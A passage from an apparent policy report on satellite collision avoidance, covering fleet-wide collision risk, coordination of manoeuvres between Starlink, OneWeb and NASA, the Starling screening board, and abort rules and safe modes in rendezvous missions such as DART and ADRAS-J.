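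Both accounts can be true. SpaceX explains in its July 2026 report that the required screening of a launch ends before the Space Force has catalogued the new satellites and begun to screen them. The gap lasts from a day to several weeks, so 48 hours after separation could easily fall within it. The report lists three failed risk reductions involving satellites from that launch. One of them is probably the encounter Nicolls described, but SpaceX gives no distances or Starlink names to confirm it. Two similar failures followed launches of Electron, an American company's rocket, so the problem is not specific to China. A useful guideline would set a deadline for the first ephemeris after release and make the satellite's operator responsible for it, because the launch company's duties may end before then.

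### From one conjunction to a whole fleet

Simple arithmetic supports Astroscale's call for limits on the risk of a whole system, since that risk grows with the number of conjunctions. Suppose a fleet has N conjunctions a year, and each has a probability p of ending in a collision after any avoidance burn. The chance of at least one collision in the year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

With 100,000 conjunctions and a residual collision risk of 1 in a million each, the chance of at least one collision is about 9.5 per cent. Reducing the residual risk to 1 in 10 million lowers that chance to about 1 per cent.

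| Conjunctions a year | Residual risk of 1 in a million each | Residual risk of 1 in 10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

The formula treats conjunctions as independent, although they are not. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times in half a year to avoid a single Chinese satellite, so an error in its tracked position could have affected many of those conjunctions. This simplification is fairly harmless because, however the events are linked, the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed N × p, which is 10 per cent for 100,000 conjunctions at 1 in a million.

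Taking Pc at face value is riskier. Suppose the software calculates a residual risk of 1 in a million from a stated position error of 100 metres, but the real error is 200 metres. For two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres, the true risk is about 1 in 6,700. If the error were understated by this much in one conjunction in a hundred, the fleet's annual risk would rise from 9.5 to about 22 per cent. An operator that understates the error in its ephemerides can therefore add more risk than a stricter threshold removes.

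To keep the annual chance of a collision at about 1 per cent, a fleet with 100,000 conjunctions a year needs an average residual risk of 1 in 10 million per conjunction, and a fleet with a million needs 1 in 100 million. SpaceX made about 356,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the year to May 2026. If each left a risk of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one collision from these conjunctions would be about 30 per cent. At 1 in 10 million, it would be about 3.5 per cent. SpaceX does not publish the residual risk, and the fleet's total risk also includes every conjunction in which a satellite did not manoeuvre because the collision probability was below the threshold. The FCC already asks for the number of conjunctions. To limit the risk of the whole fleet, a regulator would need SpaceX to supply that number and the FCC to ask for the risk that remains after each conjunction as well.

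## Who moves when both satellites can

Debris cannot move out of a satellite's way, but another working satellite might, so when two approach each other, the safe choice for each depends on what the other does. Operators usually settle this by email or phone, but two satellites that avoid collisions automatically may both act before their operators have been in touch.

### Two ways to get it wrong

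Suppose two satellites will pass 100 metres apart, one directly above the other. Their combined radius is 10 metres and the position error is 200 metres, as in the earlier examples, so the probability of collision (Pc) is about 1 in 900. Each satellite has time to raise its orbit by 800 metres. The table gives the miss distance and Pc for each combination of choices.

| | Lower satellite stays on its path | Lower satellite rises 800 m |
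|---|---|---|
| **Upper satellite stays on its path** | 100 m, 1 in 900 | 700 m, 1 in 370,000 |
| **Upper satellite rises 800 m** | 900 m, 1 in 20 million | 100 m, 1 in 900 |

The satellites are safe if exactly one moves. If both rise, they use fuel and still pass 100 metres apart, just as they would if each had waited for the other. Both could easily choose to rise, because raising the orbit makes up for some of the height that satellites in low orbit lose to air drag. A convention that the upper satellite goes up and the lower one goes down would make it safe for both to move. But both computers would have to identify the same satellite as the higher one, and they might not when the predicted gap is 100 metres and the error in the prediction is 200 metres.

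Default rules of the road, such as the Space Safety Coalition's table, tell one operator to move. They work only if the other satellite stays on its published path, which an automated satellite may not do. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and a software contractor, explains how Starlink satellites plan their burns. The software recalculates the satellite's position about every ten minutes and looks 48 hours ahead. In the last 12 hours before a burn, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change the plan. The burn typically follows within about five hours of the final plan.

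Other operators learn of such plans mainly through the Space Force's screening, which runs every eight hours. Newman and Hejduk (2024) write in *Automating Maneuvers* that operators of automated satellites need to allow 16 hours to share a plan, in case it misses one round and has to wait for the next. Software that finalises a burn five hours ahead does not leave enough time.

The delay hardly matters if the other object is debris or a satellite that keeps to its published path. But if both fleets decide late, neither can learn the other's latest plan in time, and Hejduk and colleagues call this case "simply not resolvable" with existing methods. Even an agreement that one fleet always gives way would not be enough, because while that fleet's satellite is planning to avoid a conjunction, the other might make a routine burn to keep its place in its constellation. Starlink satellites often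 make such burns daily.

Hejduk and colleagues write that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is limited, because the Cosmos satellite had been dead for years and could not manoeuvre.

### Switching off automatic avoidance in April 2021

OneWeb launched 36 satellites on 25 March 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, had to climb past Starlink-1546, which was orbiting at about 450 kilometres. According to OneWeb, the US Space Force first estimated that the two would pass within about 60 metres of each other on 3 April, with a 1.3 per cent chance of collision. Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite so that OneWeb could move safely. SpaceNews reports that he later gave The Wall Street Journal a harsher account, in which SpaceX said it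 could do nothing to avoid a collision and so switched the system off.

SpaceX gave the FCC its own chronology on 20 April. All times are in UTC:

- **1 April, 18:26.** OneWeb emails SpaceX about a Space Force warning. SpaceX replies within minutes that its satellite can manoeuvre.
- **2 April, 12:20.** OneWeb asks for more detail. SpaceX explains that its satellites move about 12 hours before closest approach if the Pc is above 1 in 100,000, its threshold at the time.
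- **2 April, 17:30.** On a call, SpaceX offers to move its satellite manually. Both companies agree to wait for the next warning message.
- **2 April, 19:15.** SpaceX recommends waiting longer. OneWeb, whose satellites need more time to plan a burn, decides to move and asks SpaceX to turn off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546. SpaceX confirms that it has done so.
- **2 April, 22:50.** OneWeb sends its plan and the new path, which the Space Force has already screened.
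- **3 April, 11:27.** OneWeb-0178 carries out its burn.

The Space Force later measured a miss distance of 1,120 metres, and the tracking company LeoLabs measured 1,072 metres. SpaceX says there was no close call because the probability of collision had fallen below any threshold for action before the burn.

According to SpaceNews, the 1.3 per cent came from a comparison of the two companies' own path data. SpaceX says OneWeb acknowledged that its files understated the error. Understating the error makes the risk look higher when the predicted miss is short. With a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 60 metres, the collision probability is about 1 in 100 if the error is 50 metres, but about 1 in 840 if it is 200 metres.

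SpaceX also told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this the next day and stood by what it had told the press. The companies agree that SpaceX switched off the system and that OneWeb moved. The weakest part of OneWeb's version is the claim that SpaceX could do nothing, which conflicts with SpaceX's account of the offer to move manually and is hard to reconcile with what McLaughlin first told The Verge.

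SpaceX had in effect used an emergency stop on one satellite at another operator's request. This let OneWeb plan a burn around a satellite that would not change course by itself. But SpaceX's chronology omits how long the command took to reach the satellite, when the company turned automatic avoidance back on, and who handled the satellite's other conjunctions in the meantime. If automatic avoidance stayed off until OneWeb's burn, the satellite flew without it for about 16 hours, or ten orbits.

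The stop also removed a backup. If the OneWeb satellite's thrusters had failed, the Starlink satellite would have moved only if somebody at SpaceX had ordered it to. SpaceX later began dividing responsibility by time, which keeps that backup.

Diana McKissock, who led data sharing at the Space Force squadron that issued the warnings, praised both companies for sharing data and getting in touch. In Universe Today's *Starlink and OneWeb have their first avoidance maneuver with each other's constellations* (2021), she called this "the art of the possible" without global regulation. The two companies had no fixed rule for who moves. In their first such case, in March 2020, they talked and the Starlink satellite then moved autonomously.

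More broadly, McLaughlin complained, in remarks quoted by The Independent, that operators without automation cannot tell what another operator's automated system is trying to do. On 14 April OneWeb asked an FCC commissioner to require SpaceX to coordinate closely with other operators and not rely solely on its automated system. SpaceX replied that OneWeb's conditions would make coordination harder and had more to do with limiting competitors than with safety.

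### The NASA agreement: one side holds still

NASA and SpaceX had already settled who moves in the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* they signed in January 2021 and announced in March. During a potential conjunction, NASA keeps its spacecraft on its planned path and the Starlink satellite moves. The stated aim is that the two sides do not "inadvertently maneuver into one another". According to NASA's announcement, the Starlink satellite may move autonomously or on a manual command. NASA told SpaceNews that no particular incident had led to the agreement.

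When it holds still, NASA must also supply accurate paths for its spacecraft, with margins of error. If a mission needs an unscreened burn within 24 hours, NASA must contact SpaceX and send updated conjunction messages. It must give at least eight hours' notice of emergency path changes.

NASA moves instead if a Starlink satellite cannot, for example after a failed launch or a fault in its guidance or propulsion. SpaceX must mark such satellites on Space-Track.org "as soon as practical" and upload new ephemerides at least three times a day. The two sides are also to set up a backup channel in case the site fails. This was a sensible precaution, since outages of the site later left three Starlink satellites without a timely warning.

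Starlink satellites in their working orbits must stay out of a box that extends 2 kilometres above and below the International Space Station and 25 kilometres from it in each horizontal direction. SpaceX must also release new satellites at least 5 kilometres above or below the station's orbit. The box is an authority limit that applies without a message to activate it, unlike the limits that the industry texts leave to negotiation during a conjunction.

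The agreement contains no emergency stop, and using one could be dangerous. NASA keeps its spacecraft on course because it expects the Starlink software to move the Starlink satellite. If SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on a satellite near a NASA spacecraft, as it did for OneWeb, both might stay on course.

SpaceX does not have to send a report after each manoeuvre. But if there is a close call or mishap, NASA and SpaceX must help each other investigate, and SpaceX must follow NASA's reporting procedures if the incident is NASA's.

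The agreement is more formal than an industry code, because officials of both sides signed it and US federal law governs it. It still gives NASA little to enforce. Both sides promise only "reasonable efforts", and the agreement creates no claims beyond those under existing law on safe satellite operations. Unresolved disputes go to the two signatories. If they cannot agree, NASA's signatory issues a written decision, which a court can review. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice, and the agreement expires no later than January 2031, after ten years.

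Hejduk and colleagues, several of whom worked for the two parties, call the arrangement effective and workable. They concede that it requires one side to make every avoidance burn and restricts the other side's freedom to change course.

### Starling: claiming a conjunction

A satellite that has to announce its burns a day ahead loses much of the benefit of planning them itself. NASA faced this problem with Starling, a swarm of four small satellites launched in July 2023 to test autonomous manoeuvres. The rocket was due to release them at 550 kilometres, in the middle of the Starlink constellation. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but Starling still had conjunctions with one layer of Starlink satellites.

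NASA and SpaceX, with Starling's software supplier, designed a screening service on the ground for the two fleets. Each operator sends the service the paths its satellites intend to fly, including planned burns. The service compares each new path with all the others it holds and returns the results, with a target of less than a minute. The operator marks every path it submits in one of three ways:

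- A "candidate" is a trial, and only the operator who submits it sees the results.
- A "candidate-definitive" path becomes the satellite's official path if the service finds no conjunction above the operator's risk limit. An operator can submit several in order of preference.
- A "definitive" path is one the satellite will fly whatever the results, for example because it cannot manoeuvre.

Hejduk and colleagues at first expected everyone to use "candidate-definitive", a rule under which whoever submitted a path that conflicted with an accepted one would have to change it. This would have kept the list of official paths free of dangerous conjunctions. They gave up the idea for several reasons. A satellite that cannot move may drift into a conjunction with an accepted path, and a solar storm can change the predictions for everybody. The rule would also have penalised operators for updating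 often, because each update could reveal a conflict that they would then have to solve, so an operator could avoid burns by updating rarely. A central computer with more elaborate rules would need private details of each fleet, and its designers would have to rewrite the rules whenever two operators changed an agreement.

The chosen system is a shared board on which operators voluntarily claim conjunctions. Each serious conjunction starts with the status "none", which means neither operator has taken a position. An operator that changes this to "claimed" promises to submit soon a new path that removes the risk without creating another serious conjunction. The other operator should then avoid changing course until the encounter is over. An operator can also choose "refused", perhaps because its satellite has failed, too little time remains for a burn, or the risk is below its own threshold.

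A claim shows the other operator which row or column of the table applies. An operator that sees "none" shortly before the encounter knows it cannot count on the other to act. A default rule gives no such warning, so if it makes the other operator responsible and that operator's control centre has lost power, nobody may notice until it is too late.

The board does not stop an operator from waiting for the other to move. If one must commit 24 hours before the encounter and the other only 12, the faster operator can leave the conjunction at "none" until the slower one has to claim it. Over a year, the slower operator could end up making all the burns. Hejduk and colleagues leave this to licensing authorities, which would issue guidance on sharing the burden and use the board's records to check compliance. Newman and Hejduk add that anyone should be able to view the records. These would serve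 as a basic post-manoeuvre report, showing who took responsibility for each conjunction and whether the new path resolved it.

The plan for the in-orbit test included two safeguards that a guideline might require. People would monitor the automated system and have "kill switches". The software would handle only low-risk conjunctions, because the team planned to lower the threshold for action far below the usual level and handle any dangerous conjunction manually.

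### What the satellites did

The team planned to run the test from January to September 2024, but one of the four satellites kept needing to reboot, so the dates moved to 20 May to 31 December. In his 2024 slides, *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, Benz reported that timing faults had so far prevented the swarm from manoeuvring autonomously, and he listed traffic coordination among the next steps.

In 2025 NASA announced that the test had succeeded. Starling accepted responsibility through the screening service, then planned and executed a manoeuvre autonomously, "resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite". When NASA revised its Starling page in March 2026, it called the same event a "conjunction simulation test". Both descriptions can be true if the team treated a harmless pass as dangerous, as planned in 2023.

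Neither account gives the number of conjunctions, their probabilities, the miss distances or the service's response time, so we can't tell whether the test met its targets, which also included detecting nearly all serious conjunctions on board. NASA describes one manoeuvre, in which Starling moved for Starlink. This is evidence that the process works from claim to burn, but not that it can handle harder cases, such as when both operators refuse to move or a Starlink satellite changes course after Starling has claimed the conjunction.

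NASA concluded that the experiment helped validate SpaceX's service. Lauri Newman, who runs NASA's collision-risk programme, said a fully automated system that can adapt to different constellations is "ideal" when operators have different risk criteria. Nathan Benz, the project manager, stressed that planning a manoeuvre can take days, and that a satellite that reacts within hours could make observations it would otherwise miss.

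NASA originally adapted its drone-traffic software for the shared ground system, but SpaceX built the version still in use and committed to keeping it running. SpaceX followed this with a public service in 2026. In January, it announced in *Stargaze* that more than a dozen operators were already testing the platform, which would be free for all and would use observations from nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras Starlink satellites use to find their orientation. The company opened the platform to outside operators on 25 August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

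Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* gives the typical response time as less than a minute, which matches the target for the experiment. The quick-start guide keeps "definitive" paths but now calls trial paths "hypothetical". The function for signalling who will move also appears to be in use, since Satcat, a software provider for satellite operators, offers a connection to it. SpaceX has also joined the US government's traffic coordination system as its tenth test user, which the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* presents as a chance to test on-demand screening at a significant scale.

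SpaceX cites an event from late 2025 to show why the platform is needed. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another satellite, whose operator did not share its path. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres. The star trackers detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance burn. SpaceX argues that a system requiring human approval might have been too slow. This is the company's own account, and SpaceX has an interest in fewer limits, but the event is a concrete example of the late conjunctions that make tight limits on a satellite's authority risky.

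### Two parties or hundreds

An agreement between two operators can cover details that no general rule would. Hejduk and colleagues give the example of OneWeb's satellites, which pass through Starlink's orbits on their way up and down. The two companies can write their own rules for these crossings, and operators could even change such rules in daily meetings while many satellites are climbing. ESA also reached an understanding with SpaceX after the Aeolus incident of 2019. Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, described it to reporters as a working arrangement based on close cooperation.

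Having a separate agreement for each pair of operators is difficult because so many are needed. For n operators the number is n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for 10 operators, 4,950 for 100 and 44,850 for 300. Many operators never come near each other, so the real number would be lower. But a company with satellites in a busy orbit would still have to program a different rule for each neighbour into its software, and a new operator would start with no agreements.

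Today's arrangements also depend on SpaceX's willingness to move. Benz says SpaceX usually takes responsibility for moving if the other operator shares its satellite's predicted path. SpaceX can do this because its satellites manoeuvre often anyway, but it could change its policy. Hejduk and colleagues doubt that making one party responsible for every manoeuvre would work with several large automated fleets.

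An agreement does not bind operators who have not signed it. No such agreement was in place when China complained in 2021 about Starlink satellites near its space station. Goldman (2026) says in *SpaceX Gen 1 and Gen 2 Semi-Annual Reports*, the July filing with the FCC, that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details, although they operate a significant portion of manoeuvrable satellites. They may be reluctant to send their plans to a platform owned by an American competitor. Newman and Hejduk suggested placing a single screening computer in a neutral country, which would suit these operators better than SpaceX's service or the US government's.

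Researchers are also looking at how much operators need to tell each other. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Under Communication Constraints* (Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026) simulates two satellites from different operators over the last 24 hours before an encounter. The satellites could exchange information only after both had passed over a ground station. They did nearly as well as satellites in constant contact, with 28.5 per cent fewer exchanges. However, the simulation left out transmission delays, and both satellites followed a joint plan calculated in advance. Competing companies would need more trust in each other to adopt a joint plan than to claim conjunctions on a board.

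ESA is funding a system for coordinating who moves, and research on satellites that agree on manoeuvres over a direct radio link. Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues require the onboard system in *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy* to handle satellites that do not cooperate too, because a link only works if both satellites have the equipment.

Operators could keep their private arrangements if they all accepted a few common rules. Hejduk and colleagues propose one such rule, that operators resolve every conjunction with a Pc above an accepted limit, such as 1 in 10,000, whoever moves. A deadline for claiming a conjunction would also be useful, with a default for any still unclaimed by then. The deadline would have to apply to both operators, who may hold licences from different countries, so their regulators would first have to agree on it.

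## Abort rules and safe modes in rendezvous missions

In a rendezvous mission, one spacecraft approaches another to inspect, repair, refuel or remove it. The approaching craft is called the servicer, and the other, which may be a dead rocket stage, is called the client. Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* dates the first civil robotic mission of this kind to November 1997, when Japan's space agency, JAXA, tested the satellites Orihime and Hikoboshi. Servicers work within metres of a client they must not hit, so their designers have had to decide in advance what the software does when an approach goes wrong.

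### Why a satellite cannot simply stop

A satellite with its engine off keeps moving at about 7.5 kilometres a second and stays in orbit. If it cancelled that speed to stand still, it would fall. An emergency stop can therefore only prevent the satellite from changing its path, which is safe if nothing else is on that path.

Near another satellite this is hard to judge by intuition, because a satellite that slows down ends up ahead. A small push Δv against the direction of travel lowers the orbit and shortens the time T that each revolution takes. Per revolution, the satellite gains on a neighbour that did not slow down by:

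gain per orbit ≈ 3 × Δv × T

Suppose a servicer is 171 metres behind its client in the same 95-minute orbit, and its thrusters fail while it is drifting backwards at 1 centimetre a second. It drops below the client's orbit and falls back about 4 metres in the first 11 minutes, then starts to catch up. After one revolution it has moved forward 171 metres to the client's position. An operator who checked only the first few minutes would see the servicer moving away and miss the collision.

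Passive safety means choosing a path that misses the client even if the servicer loses control. For example, a servicer in a circular orbit 100 metres below the client's gains about 940 metres on it per revolution and passes underneath. Air drag acts differently on the two objects and slowly changes the distance between them, so engineers have to calculate how many hours or days a path remains safe.

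The last few metres of a docking cannot be passively safe, because the servicer has to head for contact. If something goes wrong there, the servicer needs an active abort, a burn that takes it away from the client. Unlike a passively safe path, an active abort needs working sensors, computer and thrusters.

### Safe mode and the European levels of autonomy

Safe mode protects the satellite itself, mainly its power and its radio link. Designs differ, but the sequence is usually similar:

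1. The software compares readings such as battery voltage, temperature and pointing error with preset limits. It normally reacts only if a reading stays outside its limit for several checks, so that one faulty measurement does not interrupt the mission.
2. It isolates the suspect unit and tries a backup. If that does not help, the satellite enters safe mode.
3. It shuts down instruments and other functions that the satellite does not need to survive. It usually suspends stored commands too, including planned burns.
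4. It turns the solar panels towards the Sun and holds that attitude, using the simplest sensors it can rely on.
5. It sends basic data through an antenna that works in almost any orientation and waits. Engineers on the ground find the fault and restore functions one at a time, which can take hours or days.

None of these steps checks whether another object is on the satellite's path. A satellite that enters safe mode an hour before an avoidance burn will usually miss the burn, even though every step has worked.

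The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), whose handbook inspired InnoCube's Safety Cage, has an operability standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, that grades onboard autonomy on two scales, one for normal operations and one for failures.

| Level | What the satellite can do on board |
|---|---|
| E1 | Follow commands from the ground, with limited onboard functions for safety |
| E2 | Carry out a schedule that the ground has planned and uploaded |
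| E3 | Adapt its operations to events |
| E4 | Receive goals and plan its own operations to meet them |
| F1 | Put itself in a safe configuration after a failure |
| F2 | Recover from a failure and resume normal operations |

A satellite that decides on its own avoidance burns needs at least level E3, because operators cannot schedule a burn for a conjunction that has not yet been predicted. But the scale covers only what happens on board. If a computer on the ground chooses a burn and uploads it without human confirmation, the manoeuvre is autonomous even though the satellite may be no higher than E2. A licence condition that applied only from E3 upwards would therefore miss operators who automate these decisions on the ground.

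The two scales are also independent. A satellite could plan its own manoeuvres at E4 and still wait for the ground after every failure, at F1. Neighbouring operators may prefer F1 to F2, because a satellite that recovers on its own might start manoeuvring again before anyone has told them it had stopped.

### DART, which could not receive an order to stop

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, a working communications satellite, without help from the ground. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands, which they considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes the mishap that followed.

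DART's software estimated the craft's position and speed and compared the estimate with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so the new estimate drifted as well, and the software reset about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. Each time, the thrusters fired to correct errors that did not exist. Controllers saw DART using far too much propellant but could do nothing about it.

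DART also had a camera-like sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM from 200 metres. The software would switch on the distance measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, placed 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on the sensor gave an increasingly accurate direction to MUBLCOM but no distance, so DART steered straight at the satellite with its range unknown.

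DART's collision-avoidance software started 1 minute and 23 seconds before DART hit MUBLCOM. DART was closing at 1.5 metres a second at impact. If it had flown at that speed throughout, it was still about 125 metres away when the software started, which should have been enough room to avoid the collision. But the software used the same navigation data as the guidance system, and at impact those data showed MUBLCOM 130 metres away and DART backing off at 0.3 metres a second.

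Almost four minutes later, DART calculated that it was nearly out of propellant, although about 30 per cent was left, and carried out its planned departure. The collision pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit without significant damage, and the satellite returned to service after its computer reset itself.

The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision-avoidance sensing capability completely independent of the main navigation sensors. They also found that the project had analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept working badly. With a command link, the controllers would have had hours to intervene, because they noticed irregularities before the close approach began. The spacecraft would still have needed independent sensing, because the last phase took minutes and a satellite in low orbit is often out of contact.

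DART is also a poor precedent for reporting. NASA withheld the full investigation report from the public because of export-control rules and released only a ten-page overview. Other companies could learn the main causes from the overview but could not check the details against their own software.

### ELSA-d and ADRAS-J

Astroscale, the debris-removal company, had a different policy for ELSA-d, a servicer that carried its own small client satellite into orbit to practise capturing it. In a 2020 filing with the FCC, the company described a flexible mission design that gave operators "the final decision in spacecraft operations". Astroscale used this authority in January 2022, when it found faults in the servicer after releasing the client and put the autonomous capture on hold. Four of the servicer's eight thrusters had failed. In April the team brought the servicer back to within about 160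 metres of the client, but the autonomous capture never took place.

Pausing the capture was safe because people could then plan a path that kept the two craft apart. They did not have to decide in seconds, and the client, which Astroscale also controlled, was not going to do anything unexpected.

ADRAS-J, launched in February 2024, inspected the uncontrolled upper stage of a Japanese rocket that launched a climate satellite in 2009. The stage is about 11 metres long and 4 metres wide, weighs around 3 tonnes, and has no equipment to help another craft approach. ADRAS-J twice aborted an approach autonomously.

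ADRAS-J first aborted while flying around the stage from about 50 metres away, taking pictures. Astroscale reported that about a third of the way round, the onboard collision-avoidance system detected an attitude anomaly and moved the servicer away. Engineers then found the cause, and on 15 July ADRAS-J made the fly-around that produced the pictures in JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024). SpaceDaily dates the abort to June, but Astroscale's later account puts it in July.

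The second abort came at about 15 metres, on an approach that Astroscale had added to the mission JAXA had ordered. According to SatNews (2024), ADRAS-J flew in a straight line from 50 metres behind the stage, then held a position below the part that a later mission is meant to grip until its software detected an anomaly in its attitude relative to the stage. It retreated before reaching the point where a robotic arm would begin a capture, and Astroscale began an investigation. ADRAS-J operated near the stage again in July 2025.

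Astroscale believes the first abort validated the simulations it ran during development. The claim is reasonable, but it comes from the company itself, whose releases do not give the limits that the software applied. Two successful aborts show that the software could detect this type of fault in time. They do not show that it could handle the fault that caused DART to fail, in which the software has a wrong position and does not detect the error. The stage also could not manoeuvre, which made the retreat path more predictable than it would be near an active satellite.

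### What the voluntary rules require

The main industry group is CONFERS, the Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations, which started with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. CONFERS (2018) called the lack of widely accepted safety standards a major obstacle to commercial satellite servicing and set out to publish "non-binding" ones. That year it issued guiding principles on consent, legal compliance, responsible operations and transparency. It published its first design and operational practices in February 2019, according to *Industry partners establish recommended design and operational practices* (Who's On The Move, 2019).

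The principles are too general to set an abort distance, but they have affected what companies do. Astroscale replaced the terms "chaser" and "target" with "servicer" and "client" to match the principles. A study for ESA lists the CONFERS texts, as revised in October 2022, among its "applicable documents", next to ESA's own guidelines for close approaches. A voluntary text can thus become part of a contract without a regulator adopting it.

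CONFERS then gave its drafts to the International Organization for Standardization, which published ISO 24330 in July 2022. A team from 26 companies had written the drafts over 18 months. The standard defines a passively safe trajectory as one that keeps clear of a zone around the client "when control is lost". Mission plans "may include" passively safe orbits, safety zones and keep-out volumes, but the servicer must verify the plan for safety and assess its hazards. For first-time activities, the standard recommends a "crawl, walk, run" approach, with simpler operations before riskier ones.

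ISO 24330 requires trained operators who have rehearsed how to detect abnormal navigation and how "to manually intervene, if necessary". DART could not have met this requirement. The standard also requires a protocol for "timely public notification of anomalies or mishaps" that could affect others. This is closer to a post-manoeuvre report than anything in the UN guidelines, but it covers only anomalies and mishaps and sets no specific deadline.

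Japan's rules are more specific. A government working group began in December 2020 and finished common rules for servicing satellites in May 2021. The Cabinet Office included them in the guidelines it published that November. According to a 2022 abstract from a JAXA debris workshop, the work went quickly because private companies were already planning missions. The rules explain how the government interprets the licensing criteria in Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016, so an applicant who ignores them risks not getting a licence. They apply from the start of the rendezvous until the two craft separate, but not to missions that the state runs itself.

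Under the common rules, the servicer should stay on a non-collision path as far as possible, planned so that, even if it stopped working, its probability of hitting the client would stay below the usual threshold for an avoidance manoeuvre. If it has to take a collision path for the final approach or capture, the operator must set limits in advance for relative position, attitude and speed. Once the servicer exceeds a limit, the avoidance action must start automatically or, under reliable monitoring, promptly. If a fault would leave no time to wait for ground control, the satellite must be able to put itself into a safe state using its onboard systems. ADRAS-J aborted in this way at 50 and 15 metres.

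A hold point is a place where the servicer waits until a person or software confirms that it may continue. The Japanese rules require such checks at appropriate stages. Their English summary, *Japan's Guidelines on a License to Operate a Spacecraft Performing On-Orbit Servicing* (2021), from Japan's Cabinet Office, calls this "Go/No-go testing". The common rules let the operator choose a checking method that suits the importance of the decision, so software may approve its own next step.

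European practice is similar. Slides by the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space (2024) describe an approach zone around the client and a smaller keep-out zone inside it. The servicer may enter each zone only after a go decision. During the long-range approach, either the software or the ground can trigger an abort, which protects safety, or a cancel, which protects the chance of completing the mission. This distinction is useful for automated satellites in general, because an operator who wants to postpone a manoeuvre should not have to use a command designed for emergencies.

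None of these rules requires a person to approve the final approach. ISO 24330 comes closest by requiring people who can intervene. In Japan's guidelines, the authority limit is a set of conditions fixed in advance. The operator chooses their values, subject to the regulator's review, and must support its choice with simulations, including an analysis of how well the abort would perform. The FCC similarly lets applicants choose their method of disposal but requires them to show that it will probably work.

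The Japanese rules also require operators to give the government mission details and results, and to share manoeuvre plans with designated tracking organisations. An operator that loses control of a servicer must inform the government, anyone the loss might affect and, in serious cases, the public. The government publishes a summary of each mission, and the Cabinet Office's *Information and Applying for a Permission Related to the Launching of Spacecraft* lists ADRAS-J with its operator and dates, including the extra week in July 2025. Astroscale also announced both aborts, though it is easier for a company to publicise a successful abort than a failed one. Japan hopes to extend the approach abroad, and SatNews' *Japan seeks to create int'l rules on space debris removal* (2025) reported that Japanese officials would seek international rules for removing debris.

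### Halting a satellite that is avoiding something

These rules are hard to apply to ordinary satellites because "stop" means something different for them. When ADRAS-J aborted, it fired its thrusters to move away from its target. An emergency stop in a constellation instead keeps a satellite from firing its thrusters, so a satellite already heading close to another object stays on that path.

Time is also much shorter in a conjunction. DART took 83 seconds to cover its last 125 metres, while two satellites crossing at 10 kilometres a second cover that distance in about an eightieth of a second. A satellite has to act on a prediction at least half an orbit earlier, because it cannot wait until it sees the other object and then back away. A halt during that period can therefore cancel the only useful burn.

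SpaceX's manoeuvre counts give a rough idea of the risk of suspending automatic avoidance. At the current average of 42 manoeuvres a year, a Starlink satellite that goes without it for 16 hours, roughly what OneWeb's request in 2021 may have required, has about a 1 in 13 chance of missing a burn. Engineers can check a single satellite's path for those hours and plan any burn themselves. If SpaceX suspended automatic avoidance across the whole fleet for a day, it would miss about 1,100 burns. Even if every conjunction had only just crossed SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million, the chance of a collision that day would be about 1 in 2,900. The real chance would probably be higher, since some conjunctions are far above the threshold. An operator might still accept that risk for a day if the software was sending satellites into each other's way, but a fleet-wide suspension would be a poor response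 to a minor fault.

Japan has a separate text for ordinary satellites that can change orbit, *Guidelines for Collision Avoidance with Satellites, etc* (2025), from Japan's Cabinet Office. It contains a short passage on autonomous manoeuvres, which covers more of a stop, a limit and a report than any text considered so far:

- The satellite should notify the ground of the time, direction and size of a burn early enough for others to screen the new path.
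- If screening predicts a collision risk, the operator on the ground should be able to interrupt or cancel the burn.
- Burns already announced should go ahead as planned unless the ground intervenes.
- The satellite should also report the results of the burn.

The advance notice limits the software's authority, since software that has not given it should not fire the thrusters. The third point lets neighbouring operators rely on an announced path. The report could be more complete, because it covers what the burn did but not why the software chose it.

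The passage is written for a burn that itself creates the danger, such as a routine correction that would take the satellite too close to another. Cancelling such a burn returns the satellite to a safe path, but cancelling an avoidance burn can restore the danger it was meant to reduce. In the earlier example, two satellites were due to pass 100 metres apart, with a collision probability of about 1 in 900. The software plans a burn that increases the distance to 700 metres, but screening finds that the new path passes 400 metres from a third satellite of the same size, with a risk of about 1 in 5,900. That is above the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, so an operator who cancelled every burn that failed screening would restore a risk more than six times as high.

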